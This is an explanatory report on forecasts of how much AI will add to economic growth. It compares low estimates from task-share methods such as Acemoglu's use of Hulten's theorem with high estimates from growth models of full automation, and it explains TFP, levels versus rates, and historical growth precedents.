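# Economic forecasts of AI-driven growth, and why economists have paid little attention to transformative AI

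## What the forecasts measure and how far apart they are

Since 2023, economists, banks, public institutions and AI companies have published forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. The highest are several hundred times the lowest. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects forecasts for the decade from 2025 to 2035. Most economists in the collection expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Most AI insiders, meaning staff and leaders of AI companies and researchers who work closely with them, expect it to add between 3 and 30 points. The US economy has lately grown by 2 to 2.5% a year, so even the low end of the insiders' range would more than double its growth.

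There are exceptions on both sides. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a scenario in which growth reaches about 18% a year, while Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects growth to stay near its usual 2%. A few estimates fall between the two camps, such as the 2.8 points that Cunningham lists for a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

Newer work has not narrowed the range. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put AI's contribution to world growth at 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year in the medium term, according to a Reuters story that AL24 News carried. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, sets out three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage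 point to growth by 2030, while in the most extreme the economy is growing by 15% a year by then.

### GDP, labor productivity and total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the US figures and adjusts them for inflation to get "real" GDP. GDP growth here means the yearly percentage rise in real GDP, and excess growth is the amount AI adds to it compared with a world without AI. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's updated projections* reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects growth of 1.8% a year to 2036 and credits AI with 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth, so excess growth is about 0.1 of the 1.8 points.

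Many forecasts instead predict productivity, which has two common measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital (such as machines, buildings and software). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with trench diggers. One firm has ten workers who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. A second firm digs a mile a day with two workers and an excavator, so its labor productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same TFP. A third firm, also with two workers and an excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. Its TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because it schedules the work better or has more skilled operators.

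The bureau's handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, gives the link between the two measures:

growth of labor productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's share of costs × growth of capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth of workers' skills)

A gain in TFP therefore tends to produce a larger gain in labor productivity, because firms respond by buying more equipment. If capital's share is a third, skills stay the same, and capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, the formula becomes g = TFP growth + g/3, where g is the growth of labor productivity. So g is one and a half times TFP growth. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), finds roughly this ratio. It puts AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 in labor productivity. Both ranges express the same forecast, though a reader who saw them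 in separate news stories could easily take them for rival ones.

Cunningham's collection lists all these measures in one column, even though the forecasts also cover different places and periods. The table gives nine of its entries, with the estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu at the bottom and that of the research group Epoch AI at the top. The other seven are from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania), the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB), the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and Korinek and Suh.

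| Forecast | Points a year in the collection | What the number measures | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | TFP | US, ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP | US, to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | Productivity | Europe, five years |
| ECB (2025) | 0.29 | TFP | Euro area, ten years |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | Labor productivity | G7 countries most exposed to AI, ten years |
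| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Labor productivity | US, ten years after wide adoption |
| BIS (2024) | 2.5 | GDP | Model economy, ten years |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Total growth of output | Scenario with full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | 30 | Total growth of world output | By 2035 |

The top two entries are total growth rates, so finding the excess growth means subtracting the 2 or 3 percentage points that would have come without AI. They are also what a model produces under certain assumptions, not necessarily what its makers expect. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, has said "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the US over the next ten years. Goldman's ten years begin only once most businesses have adopted the technology, which may be well after 2025.

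These differences explain only a small part of the spread. Converting a TFP figure to labor productivity multiplies it by about one and a half, and estimates for Europe and the US differ by a similar factor or somewhat more, but the highest figure in the table is more than 400 times the lowest.

### Levels and rates

It is also easy to confuse how large an economy becomes (its level) with how fast it grows each year (its rate). Small differences in the rate compound. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years and takes 35 years to double. At 4.7% it doubles in 15 years, and at 30% it is almost 14 times as large after ten. At the other end of the range, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year for ten years makes the economy 0.7% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is less than half a year's growth at 2%.

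Forecasters use both forms, sometimes in the same document. Goldman Sachs wrote that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, a level, and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, a rate that comes to about 16% over the decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) mixes the two forms when it calls the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek "25-fold", because it compares Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's 18% a year. When both are expressed as annual rates, the gap is about 250-fold.

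Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* takes this to mean growth of 100% a year. That may be right, but the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling takes. Two doublings within the decade would need only about 15% a year, the top of the 10 to 15% range that, according to the same piece, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested.

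A high growth rate can also take time to raise GDP substantially. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, but GDP that year is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI, because nearly all of the difference arises after 2027.

The remaining distinction is between a one-time gain in output and a lasting increase in growth. Once every firm has adopted a technology that makes work cheaper, the economy stays richer, but growth falls back to its old rate. Penn Wharton forecasts a one-time gain of this kind. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and the total gain rises from 1.5% in 2035 to only 3.7% in 2075. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek considered a case with both a one-time gain of 18% spread over ten years and a permanent extra percentage point of annual growth from faster innovation. Output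 then nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with an increase of a third in their baseline. The two kinds of gain can look similar in a single decade of data.

### How fast economies have grown before

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Charles Jones is a growth economist at Stanford and a co-author of the Anthropic scenarios. The steadiness of that figure is the skeptics' favorite fact. Electrification, antibiotics, the computer and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, none of them visibly lifted the trend. It may have taken all of them just to keep it going. (The figure is per person. Total GDP has grown faster because the population has grown as well.)

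US GDP grew by roughly 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, the best long stretch in living memory. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who looks at rising education, cheaper computing and the coming internet and predicts that growth will double. The prediction would have been reasonable, but growth slumped instead. Recent performance has been weaker still. Across the G7, labor productivity rose by just 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD figure cited in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Even the cautious forecasts look substantial by comparison, since an extra half a percentage point a year would almost double that rate.

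The examples of growth near 10% come from countries that were catching up with richer ones. China's GDP grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, doubling roughly every seven years. In a debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Epoch model, notes that double-digit growth has happened many times in such countries. These cases show that factories, cities and institutions can expand at that pace. They are weaker evidence about economies already at the technological frontier, which have no richer country to copy from. No frontier economy has kept up double-digit growth for decades.

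The industrial revolution is the usual precedent for a lasting change in the growth rate, and it was slow. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that productivity in England grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The later rate is about 0.5% a year, less than the OECD's upper estimate of what AI alone will add to annual TFP growth. A magazine article, *Eureka all day long* (2025), puts world growth at 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, and 2.8% in the 20th century. These figures offer a precedent for another tenfold rise if one compares ratios, since growth became 28 times as fast. But growth rose by less than 3 percentage points over more than two centuries, so they offer no precedent for a jump of 27 points within a decade or two.

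### AGI, transformative AI and explosive growth

People who expect a break with these trends use a few overlapping terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whatever form it takes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

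That is a loose standard, because the industrial revolution's effect was enormous but gradual. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, puts the rise in living standards in advanced economies since then at about twentyfold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define transformative AI numerically, as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. US TFP has grown by about 1% a year over the long run, so the threshold is growth of 3 to 5% a year, or perhaps 4.5 to 7.5% in labor productivity once investment has caught up.

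*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, around ten times the present rate. This is a much higher threshold than the one economists use for transformative AI, so AI could be transformative in their sense while growth stays far below 30%. A person could also expect AGI soon but doubt that it will quickly become transformative or cause explosive growth.

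### What AI can do in December 2026

Many of the forecasts rest on evidence about much weaker systems than those now in use. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, for example, relies on a 2023 study of which tasks language models could help with. The best models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had long been open. More than a billion people use AI. Performance is still uneven, and physical work lags well behind. In May 2026, AI Frontiers noted that robots still struggled to fold laundry. A forecast from 2023 or 2024 that assumed little progress in cognitive work is out of date on that point, though it may still be right about how slowly an economy changes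 in response.

Several kinds of evidence help in judging which forecasts are closest to the truth. Most of the low forecasts start from the share of existing tasks that AI can do, and most of the high ones from theories of growth in an economy where machines can do nearly all work. There is also a long argument over whether double-digit growth by 2040 is plausible. Productivity statistics to date provide some evidence, as do interest rates, share prices and bets, since investors have money at stake on the question. The economics literature on AGI is a different kind of evidence. It is small for such a large subject, and economists and their critics disagree about why.

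## Forecasts from the share of tasks AI can do

Most of the low forecasts come from multiplying two estimates, the share of the economy's work that AI will affect and how much cheaper AI will make that work. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, applied this method to AI that year, and public institutions and university groups have since produced their own versions. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, so it is unusually easy to see why the forecasts differ.

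### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $100 producing everything it makes, and $5 of that goes on writing routine letters. AI then makes the letters 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce the same things for $99, or about 1% more for the original $100, so TFP has risen by about 1%. In general:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

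The formula ignores the adjustments firms will make when letters become cheaper, such as writing more of them, moving staff and changing prices. These adjustments add little to output when the change is small. If firms were already spending their money sensibly, the last dollar spent on letters was worth about as much as the last dollar spent on anything else, so moving a dollar from one to the other gains almost nothing. In the example, output rises by 1.01% if the mix of letters and other work stays the same, and by 1.12% if firms keep spending $5 on letters and get more of them.

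The approximation gets worse when savings are large, because the share of spending that goes to the cheaper task can change a lot. If other tasks stay slow and costly and nothing can replace them, they hold back total output. The formula also assumes that prices roughly reflect costs. It gives the size of a one-time rise in output, but the forecaster has to decide how many years the rise will take.

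### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) splits each half of the formula in two, which leaves four numbers to estimate. The inputs below come from the version that first circulated in 2024.

Acemoglu starts with exposure, the share of GDP in tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, which he estimates at 19.9%. The figure draws on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, who rated how much of each task in a US database of occupations AI could perform. He assumes that within ten years firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for only 23% of the exposed tasks. Multiplying the two percentages gives tasks worth 4.6% of GDP.

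For the savings, he averages two experiments. In one, professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks saved 40%. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant got 14% more done. The average is 27%. That is a saving on labor only, and these tasks also use offices, computers and other capital, so he multiplies by labor's share of the costs, 57%, and gets a total saving of 15.4%. Then:

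4.6% of GDP × 15.4% saving = 0.71%

This is the gain over the whole decade, or 0.07 points a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he would have found 0.71 points a year plausible.

The revised version puts labor's share at 53.5%, which lowers the ten-year gain slightly, to 0.66%. The gain in GDP is larger once it includes the extra investment that follows. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu's published estimate is that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years. BNP Paribas similarly describes a global scenario in which a 2.4% gain in TFP over a decade leads to 4% more GDP.

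Acemoglu also lowers his estimate to account for hard tasks. The experiments covered work that AI can learn easily because it is clear what a good result looks like. Much other work depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success, and he expects smaller savings there. In the 2024 version, this adjustment lowers the ten-year gain from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. In the published version, it leaves a gain of about 0.05% a year.

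### How Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on growth through innovation, and Simon Bunel of the Bank of France put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use 60% for exposure, 50% for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, 40% for the labor saving and 57% for labor's share:

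0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations, and its page lets readers enter their own numbers. The last column below, added for this report, uses logarithms to divide the tenfold gap among the inputs, because the inputs are multiplied together.

| Input | Acemoglu, revised | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
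|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labor-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

Exposure makes the largest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's case is weakest there. Their 60% comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues that looks at the abilities each occupation needs rather than its tasks. The study does not give a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume it would be similar. They also cite a study of individual tasks that found only 18.5% of them exposed in advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. A broad measure of exposure also includes many tasks where AI can help only a little, and it seems generous to credit all of them with a 40% saving.

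Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about profitability. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. It is the share of vision tasks for which AI would have paid off for US firms at the prices of the time. Keeping it at 23% for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At roughly that pace, half of the exposed tasks become profitable within ten years in Svanberg and colleagues' model. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Computer vision may also be a poor guide to language models, since a firm often has to build a vision system for one particular job, while a general chatbot can do many.

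The labor saving depends on which experiments to include. Aghion and Bunel add a study in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow. They also use a later result from the customer service study, where the gain grew from 14% in the first month to about 25%. The average of 56, 40 and 25 is about 40. (They treat a gain in output as an equal cut in cost, which is a little generous. Someone who does 25% more in an hour has cut the labor cost of each piece of work by 20%.)

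Combining Acemoglu's 20% exposure with the rest of Aghion and Bunel's numbers gives about 0.23 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel give a range from 0.07 points, which is Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.24 points, depending on which studies one picks for each input.

They also check their estimate against history. During the spread of electricity in Europe, labor productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. In the US computer boom it rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, a gain of 0.8 points. If AI is as important as these technologies and arrives on a similar schedule, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points for a while. This makes their estimate of 0.68 look reasonable, especially as it is for TFP and the historical figures are for labor productivity. But the comparison assumes that AI is as important as electricity and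 computers, which is the main question.

### One set of ratings, two measures of exposure

Estimates of exposure differ even when they are based on the same study. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), the Penn Wharton forecast, starts from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues as Acemoglu does, but finds that 40% of GDP is exposed, twice his figure.

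Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do: none, less than half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, and all of it. For convenience, they gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon argues that Acemoglu mistook these scores for percentages. Acemoglu was counting tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the 50 to 90% band, which had a score of 0.5. Arnon includes these tasks with a weight of 70%, the middle of the band. He also tries using the original scores as weights, which gives 38%.

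Arnon's reading follows the original definitions, so 20% looks too low even as a summary of the ratings when Acemoglu used them. Correcting it would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3% over ten years. That is still small, but the doubling comes entirely from reading one scale differently, without any change in assumptions about how good AI will become.

Arnon estimates that AI could do 76% of the work in office and administrative jobs and 63% in computing and mathematical jobs, but only 23% of the work done by doctors, nurses and other health practitioners and 9% in construction. By the same estimates, AI has no potential to replace workers in 29% of jobs, and only about 1% of jobs are fully exposed.

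Arnon doubles the exposure but forecasts a gain of only 1.5% in the level of GDP by 2035, because he keeps the 23% from computer vision as his starting point for the share of exposed tasks that firms will automate, and because he assumes adoption takes time. He bases the pace of adoption on earlier technologies such as the personal computer and cloud computing, which 40 to 50% of workers were using ten years after launch. He forecasts that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030.

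Arnon allows for some progress, expecting the average labor saving to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the affected share of GDP to rise from just under 10% to about 15%. With labor's share at 57%, the starting values give a long-run gain of 1.3% and the later ones about 3.4%. More than half of the long-run gain therefore depends on these assumed improvements.

### Forecasts by banks, consultancies and public institutions

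The forecasts of 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. They appeared within months of the first widely used chatbots, when there was little data on the chatbots' economic effects. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and it counted both the savings and what displaced workers would produce in new jobs. The consulting firm McKinsey published two figures that are easy to confuse. It estimated that generative AI alone would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, and that all automation together, including robots, could add up to about 3.5 points. Haskel and Corrado cite the larger figure as the top of the range for AI.

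Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in effect used Hulten's formula. As an illustration, they assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work was about 60% of the economy, which gives a total gain of 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. This is far above Acemoglu's result because they applied the 30% gain to all cognitive work, without excluding tasks where AI is unprofitable.

Later forecasts by public institutions are more detailed. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates exposure and adoption separately for each industry, then uses a model of how industries buy from one another to estimate the total productivity gain. Cheaper legal services, for instance, also lower costs for the manufacturers that use them. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, draw on this work and related studies to compare the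 G7 countries. They expect AI to raise annual TFP growth by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points in the US, and by up to 50% less in the other countries, where exposed industries such as finance and software are smaller and adoption may be slower.

The most recent official estimate for the US is still near the low end of the forecasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) listed wider use of generative AI among the factors affecting growth, alongside slow growth of the workforce. Fortune (2026) reports CBO's estimate that AI will make output 1% higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been. This is a difference in the level of output, and it matches CBO's figure of 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

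| Forecast | Result | Method | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (historical) | 1.5 points a year of labor productivity | Work that AI could take over, plus the output of displaced workers in new jobs | Ten years after wide adoption |
| McKinsey, 2023 (historical) | 0.1–0.6 points a year of labor productivity from generative AI | Hours of work that technology could automate, with a range of adoption speeds | To 2040 |
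| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 (historical) | Output 18% higher, or 1.7 points a year, plus 1 point from faster innovation | Share of cognitive work × assumed gain | Ten years; innovation effect permanent |
| BIS, 2024 | 2.5 points a year of GDP | An assumed productivity gain, put through a model of several industries | Ten years |
| OECD, 2024: *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 points a year of TFP | Savings, exposure and adoption by industry, with links between industries | Ten years |
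| OECD authors, 2025: Filippucci and colleagues | 0.3–0.7 points a year of TFP in the US | Review of OECD work and related studies | Ten years |
| ECB, 2025 | 0.29 points a year of TFP | Acemoglu's approach with inputs for the euro area | Ten years |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 points a year of productivity | Acemoglu's approach with inputs for Europe | Five years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025: Arnon | GDP 1.5% higher; at most 0.2 points in any year | Acemoglu's formula, with an adoption timetable and rising savings | To 2035, extended to 2075 |
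| CBO, 2026 | Output 1% higher, or 0.1 points a year | Addition to the agency's own projection of TFP | To 2036 |

Several of the forecasts in the table use the same exposure ratings and the same few experiments, and the BIS result follows largely from its assumed productivity gain. Agreement among the ten forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Haskel and Corrado treat AI as an innovation rather than counting the tasks it can do. They work from what firms invest in software, data, research and other intangible assets, and from how much such investment has contributed to growth in the past. A 2026 abstract, published by MS2Discovery for a talk by Haskel, gives a central estimate of as much as 1 percentage point a year of US labor productivity growth and about 0.3 in Europe. This is at the upper end of the OECD's range. It lends some support to the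 view that Acemoglu's estimate is too low, but it assumes that AI investment will contribute to growth roughly as software did.

### Anthropic's estimate from the use of Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published an estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, or 1.1 points to TFP growth. The estimate also uses Hulten's theorem, but its inputs come from people's use of the company's model, Claude, instead of from experiments.

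The researchers took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80%. They matched the tasks to jobs in the US occupational database, had Claude estimate how much of each job the tasks take up, and weighted the results by wages. They counted no gain from tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They assumed that the whole economy would adopt the technology over ten years, and that AI's abilities and people's skill in using it would stay at 2025 levels.

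An 80% saving is three times Acemoglu's figure, and it is probably too high. Claude had no record of the time people spent checking or rewriting its work afterwards. In a test on 1,000 real software tasks, its estimates of how long the work would take had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, so Claude was almost as accurate as the developers, but neither was very accurate. Controlled experiments have mostly found smaller savings, and at least one found that AI made no difference or slowed people down.

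Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January, using a million conversations and a similar number of records from business customers. Accounting for tasks at which Claude failed lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for ordinary users and 1.0 for business use. The original estimate also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks in a job. If the elasticity is 0.5, so that one task less easily makes up for another, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or between 0.6 and 0.8 once failures are also counted.

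An example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a worker spends 20 of every 100 minutes on a task that AI makes five times as fast. If the job needs the same mix of tasks as before, those 20 minutes become four, the whole job takes 84 minutes, and output per hour rises by 19%. Anthropic's formula gives this result with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, the worker does much more of the faster task and the gain is 38%. The 1.8-point estimate therefore depends on firms finding good uses for a lot of extra AI-assisted work. A programmer with a long list of unwritten features may well have such uses, but a teacher who can write lesson plans in minutes doesn't need five times as many.

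The result also depends on how rare tasks are treated. The January calculation includes only tasks that make up at least 0.02% of conversations, a cutoff the researchers chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Including every task they could observe would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year. The estimate is much less certain than its decimal place implies, and it could be too high or too low. Anthropic described the original number as an exercise, not a prediction, but in September 2026, at an event at Harvard, the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, still gave 1.8 points for current models and usage, as Zhao (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

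### How serious are the omissions?

Critics object that these forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock, assume its abilities stay at about their 2023 level, and leave out its effect on research.

The forecasters generally accept the description of AI as a one-time shock. Aghion and Bunel call the gain transitory, and Arnon projects that growth will return almost to its old rate. The description is accurate unless AI keeps improving fast enough to matter. Each improvement would then bring a new one-time gain, and a series of such gains looks the same as faster growth for as long as it lasts.

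The complaint about abilities is therefore more important, and the evidence on it favors the critics. The writing experiment that Acemoglu included in his average used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the customer service experiment used a tool of similar age that suggested replies. Neither involved anything like the agents of late 2026. Acemoglu answered this kind of objection in advance in a 2024 essay, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. He conceded that nobody can say with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but argued that most of its effects in the next decade must come from "existing technologies and improvements to them".

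That is a fair defense of the method, since new technologies do take years to spread and the agents of 2026 are improved versions of the language models of 2023. But it does little to justify his inputs, which leave almost no room for the improvements he mentions. A forecast for the decade to 2034 should use at least a rough estimate of how capable and cheap AI will be halfway through.

Acemoglu's formula can also give high growth. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues comes to about 2.25 points a year of TFP growth when MIT Stone Center multiplies its inputs in much the same way. The inputs could be higher still. If 80% of GDP is exposed, firms automate 80% of the exposed tasks and labor costs on those tasks fall by 80%, then with labor's share at 57% the simple product is 29% over ten years, or about 3 points a year. Anthropic's way of adding up large savings would give about 6.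 Extra investment might raise output by half as much again, so the effect on labor productivity would be between 4 and 9 points a year. The approximation is least accurate for changes this large, and these inputs are hardly a forecast. But someone who expects very capable AI and rapid adoption can get a result from the formula that is within the AI insiders' range of 3 to 30 points, though well below the top of it.

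Acemoglu argues that AI will save less on hard tasks, and later evidence partly supports this. Anthropic's January report found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. AI has advanced fastest in software and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. Such work may be very difficult for people, but it is "easy" in Acemoglu's sense because success is clear. It is still uncertain how far AI's progress will carry over to tasks where success is less clear, such as managing a department or settling a family dispute. But Acemoglu's own adjustment for hard tasks lowers the forecast by only about a quarter, which is small compared with the tenfold disagreement over the other inputs.

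Acemoglu's paper describes four ways AI can raise productivity, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique from the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses. Acemoglu's 0.71% total covers AI taking over more tasks and AI helping workers with the tasks they keep. It excludes improvements to tasks that machines already do, and entirely new tasks and products. Arnon also leaves out new products and changes in quality, though he notes that AI could make quality worse as well as better.

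The largest omission may be AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers find new ideas faster, it could raise productivity even in industries that don't use AI in their daily work. A better battery would benefit a trucking firm that doesn't use AI. Aghion and Bunel say that their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason, and they expect this effect, unlike the gain from cheaper tasks, to raise the growth rate permanently. They add that it may be slow to arrive. An AI system can propose several million new materials, for example, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

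None of these forecasts derives the size of that effect from data on tasks. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume one extra percentage point a year, while Aghion and Bunel call the effect difficult to quantify and leave it out. Economists can't tell from the hours AI saves a chemist what the chemist will discover, or how much the discovery will be worth to everyone else. For that, they need a theory of how ideas produce growth.

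## Growth theory when AI can do nearly all work

Economies grow mainly when people use part of what they produce to build more machines and buildings, or find ideas that let the same machines and workers produce more. Both have always needed human labor, which limits growth because it can't be manufactured as machines can. AI that could do nearly all work would loosen this limit in production, research or both, and a small group of economists has worked out what would happen to growth in each case.

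In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) survey how AI could affect growth. In standard models, AI can lower growth, raise it to a new steady rate, or make it keep accelerating. In the most extreme models, output becomes infinite on a definite date (a mathematical singularity). Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out infinite output, and they treat such models as a guide to what might happen until the economy runs short of something like land or energy.

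### Machines that can do every job

The growth of an economy's capital follows from three numbers:

growth of capital = saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses round figures for the US. People save and invest 20% of output, capital loses 5% of its value a year, and the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, so annual output is 40 cents per dollar of capital. The formula gives growth of 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year.

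If Americans doubled their saving rate to 40%, capital would at first grow by 11% a year. But firms would soon have more excavators than drivers, so each new machine would add less output than the one before. Output per dollar of capital would fall, and growth would drop back. This is why economists don't expect higher saving alone to raise growth permanently.

The shortage of drivers disappears if machines can do every task, including building and running other machines. Doubling capital then doubles output, so output per dollar of capital need not fall as capital grows. The formula now gives the growth of the whole economy for as long as people keep investing. Economists call this an AK model, because output is a constant, A, times capital, K. With saving at 30% and depreciation at 5%, annual output of 0.3 per dollar of capital gives growth of 4% a year, and output of 0.7 gives 16%. Growth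 of 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, requires output of about 1.17, which means machines produce goods worth their own price in a little over ten months.

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth. At the present values of 20% and 0.40, the formula still gives 3%. Growth would depend on how much a dollar spent on machines that replace workers produces each year, and there is good reason to expect more than 40 cents at first. A $40,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $60,000 produces $1.50 a year for each dollar it cost. That return would decline as robots multiplied, wages fell, and building sites and minerals became scarcer, but nobody knows where it would settle.

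Machines also get better. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of US machines at the tasks they do has risen by about 4% a year since 1950. If that continued after full automation, output per dollar of capital would rise from 0.40 to 0.88 in 20 years. With saving at 30%, capital's growth rate would rise from 7% to 21% a year and keep rising.

The 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario is a steady rate, as in an AK model. With saving at 30% and depreciation at 5%, it would require about $0.77 of output per dollar of capital. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines move up the ranking. Much of their paper concerns wages. According to Ruan's summary in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, while extra capital makes the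 remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can keep rising if people can always find more complex work, but if the complexity of human work has an upper limit and machines reach it, people compete with machines on every task.

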